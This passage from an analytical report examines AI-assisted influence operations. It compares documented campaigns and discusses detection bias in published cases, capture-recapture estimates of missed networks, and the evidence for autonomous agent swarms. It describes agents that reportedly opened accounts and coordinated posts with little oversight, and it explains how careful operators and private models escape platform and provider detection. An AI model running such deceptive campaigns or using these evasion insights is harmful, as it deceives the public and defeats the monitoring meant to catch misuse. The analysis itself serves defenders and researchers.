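| Iranian and Chinese campaigns in the Times | Agents coordinated posts and interactions | No clear detail | Agents opened accounts on up to four |
| IntelEye | Agents ran accounts that the company had bought | Posts took opposite sides | No clear detail |
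| Meta's Israel-based network | People gave accounts fixed roles | Model fitted comments to posts | Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X and websites |
| Burke Institute | People directed the personas | Model wrote posts and biographies | At least six, including Telegram and YouTube |
| OpenAI's Iranian operation | People chose the outlets and stories | Model polished articles and wrote comments in two languages | Social media and about a dozen publications |

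Tone adaptation is the best-documented technique, which is unsurprising because it requires only a model that can write. Operators also routinely work across platforms, but Spamouflage did so without agents. Only the Times investigation reports that agents opened the accounts themselves.

The table leaves out irregular timing because these cases include no clear example of it. Meta describes no network in which a model chose when to post, and the timing evidence it does give points to the older habit of acting in unison. The Ukrainian and Bulgarian accounts posted the same text within moments of one another, and a Russian network aimed at Hungary renamed its dormant Pages simultaneously just before launching its campaign. The operators had prepared some of those Pages months in advance, with legitimate news to make them look authentic.

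There is also some evidence of adaptation, though it is limited. Doppelganger, the Russian operation known for copying newspaper websites, stopped its daily activity on Meta's platforms in late January 2026. It returned in March with the same mass-produced advertisements, now aimed at Hungary before its election. Meanwhile, people linked to the operation started smaller campaigns with different tactics in Armenia, Moldova and the United States. Meta attributes this change to years of enforcement. Unlike the simulated campaigns, Doppelganger had to respond to a detector, and people appear to have made the adjustments over months.

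### Only caught campaigns appear in the reports

Meta concludes that behavioural detection still works because it found the networks in its report through signals that it considers difficult to mask entirely, even with AI. But its reports include only the operations it detected, so they cannot show what share of all operations Meta catches, and that share could be small.

The same problem can make published cases look cruder than operations are. For example, if 100 operations are active each year, half of them crude and half careful, and the careful ones get better at hiding in the second year, that year's published cases could look cruder even though the mix of operations hasn't changed.

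| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Crude operations caught | 40 of 50 | 40 of 50 |
| Careful operations caught | 10 of 50 | 5 of 50 |
| Operations missed | 50 | 55 |
| Crude share of those caught | 80% | 89% |

Detection got worse, but anyone reading only the published cases would see fewer operations and a larger proportion of crude ones, which would look like progress. The crudeness of the agent campaigns in the Times may therefore reflect which agents investigators can find more than how well agents can hide.

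Careless operators are easier to detect, but companies may choose to publish the more striking cases. Anthropic states that the cases in its September 2026 report "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel activity it has found. Counting published cases is therefore a poor way to measure how common any tactic is. Companies also have an interest in how the results look, since Meta wants to show that its defences work and AI providers want to show that they catch misuse.

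Delays in exposing operations add to the uncertainty. The first article by the seven invented journalists appeared in July 2025, and OpenAI exposed them in October 2026, the same month as their latest article. Anyone who reviewed the public evidence in the summer of 2026 would have missed an operation that had already been running for a year.

Comparing what independent investigators find would give a better idea of how many networks they miss. Suppose a platform finds 20 networks from its own data, an AI company finds 10 from its logs, and 5 appear on both lists. The platform found half of the networks on the AI company's list, so if the two searches are independent, it probably found about half of all networks. The total would then be about 40. The two lists contain 25 different networks, so both investigators missed about 15. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate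 animal populations.

The estimate would probably be too low for influence operations. A careless operator is likely to end up on both lists, which inflates the overlap, and one who uses a private model will never appear in an AI company's logs. Companies would also have to record which networks they found before receiving a tip. Meta already credits OpenAI with the information that led it to the Burke Institute network, so that network would not count as one Meta found by itself, although Meta may then have used its usual signals to map the accounts.

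Meta's verdict still deserves some weight. Meta reports that its systems typically block Doppelganger's advertisements before anyone sees them. The operation has also split into smaller campaigns after years of removals, which suggests that detection hurts it. This is good evidence about a persistent operation that Meta knows well and that puts volume ahead of disguise, but much weaker evidence about a patient network of agents that Meta has never encountered. Meta describes the defenders' advantage as real "but likely not indefinite".

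### Evidence for autonomous swarms

Three weeks after the Times investigation, Schroeder and colleagues wrote that there was no clear evidence of fully autonomous swarms conducting influence operations at scale. They presented their work on Mali and Ethiopia as a scenario for the future.

The campaigns described in the Times come closer to a swarm than any earlier public case, since groups of agents reportedly opened accounts, posted and coordinated with little human help. But a swarm must also keep lasting identities and memory and adapt to the responses it gets, and the published descriptions do not establish that these agents did either.

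"At scale" has no agreed threshold. IntelEye's roughly 1,000 working accounts would be a large network compared with Meta's influence cases, most of which had fewer than 150 accounts, Pages and Groups, but a tiny one compared with the scam network of more than 500,000. Schroeder and colleagues' statement is defensible by either comparison, because the evidence of autonomy is incomplete at any size. The stronger claim that agents do not yet run influence campaigns at all would be harder to defend.

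Clear evidence may be slow to arrive even if swarms are already operating. Meta removed the network of Iranian accounts without reporting whether agents were running it. The most informative evidence would be the controller's records, including the instructions, each agent's stored memory and every point at which a person stepped in. When operators run the model themselves, those records are on their own machines, so investigators would probably need a seizure, a leak or an insider to get them.
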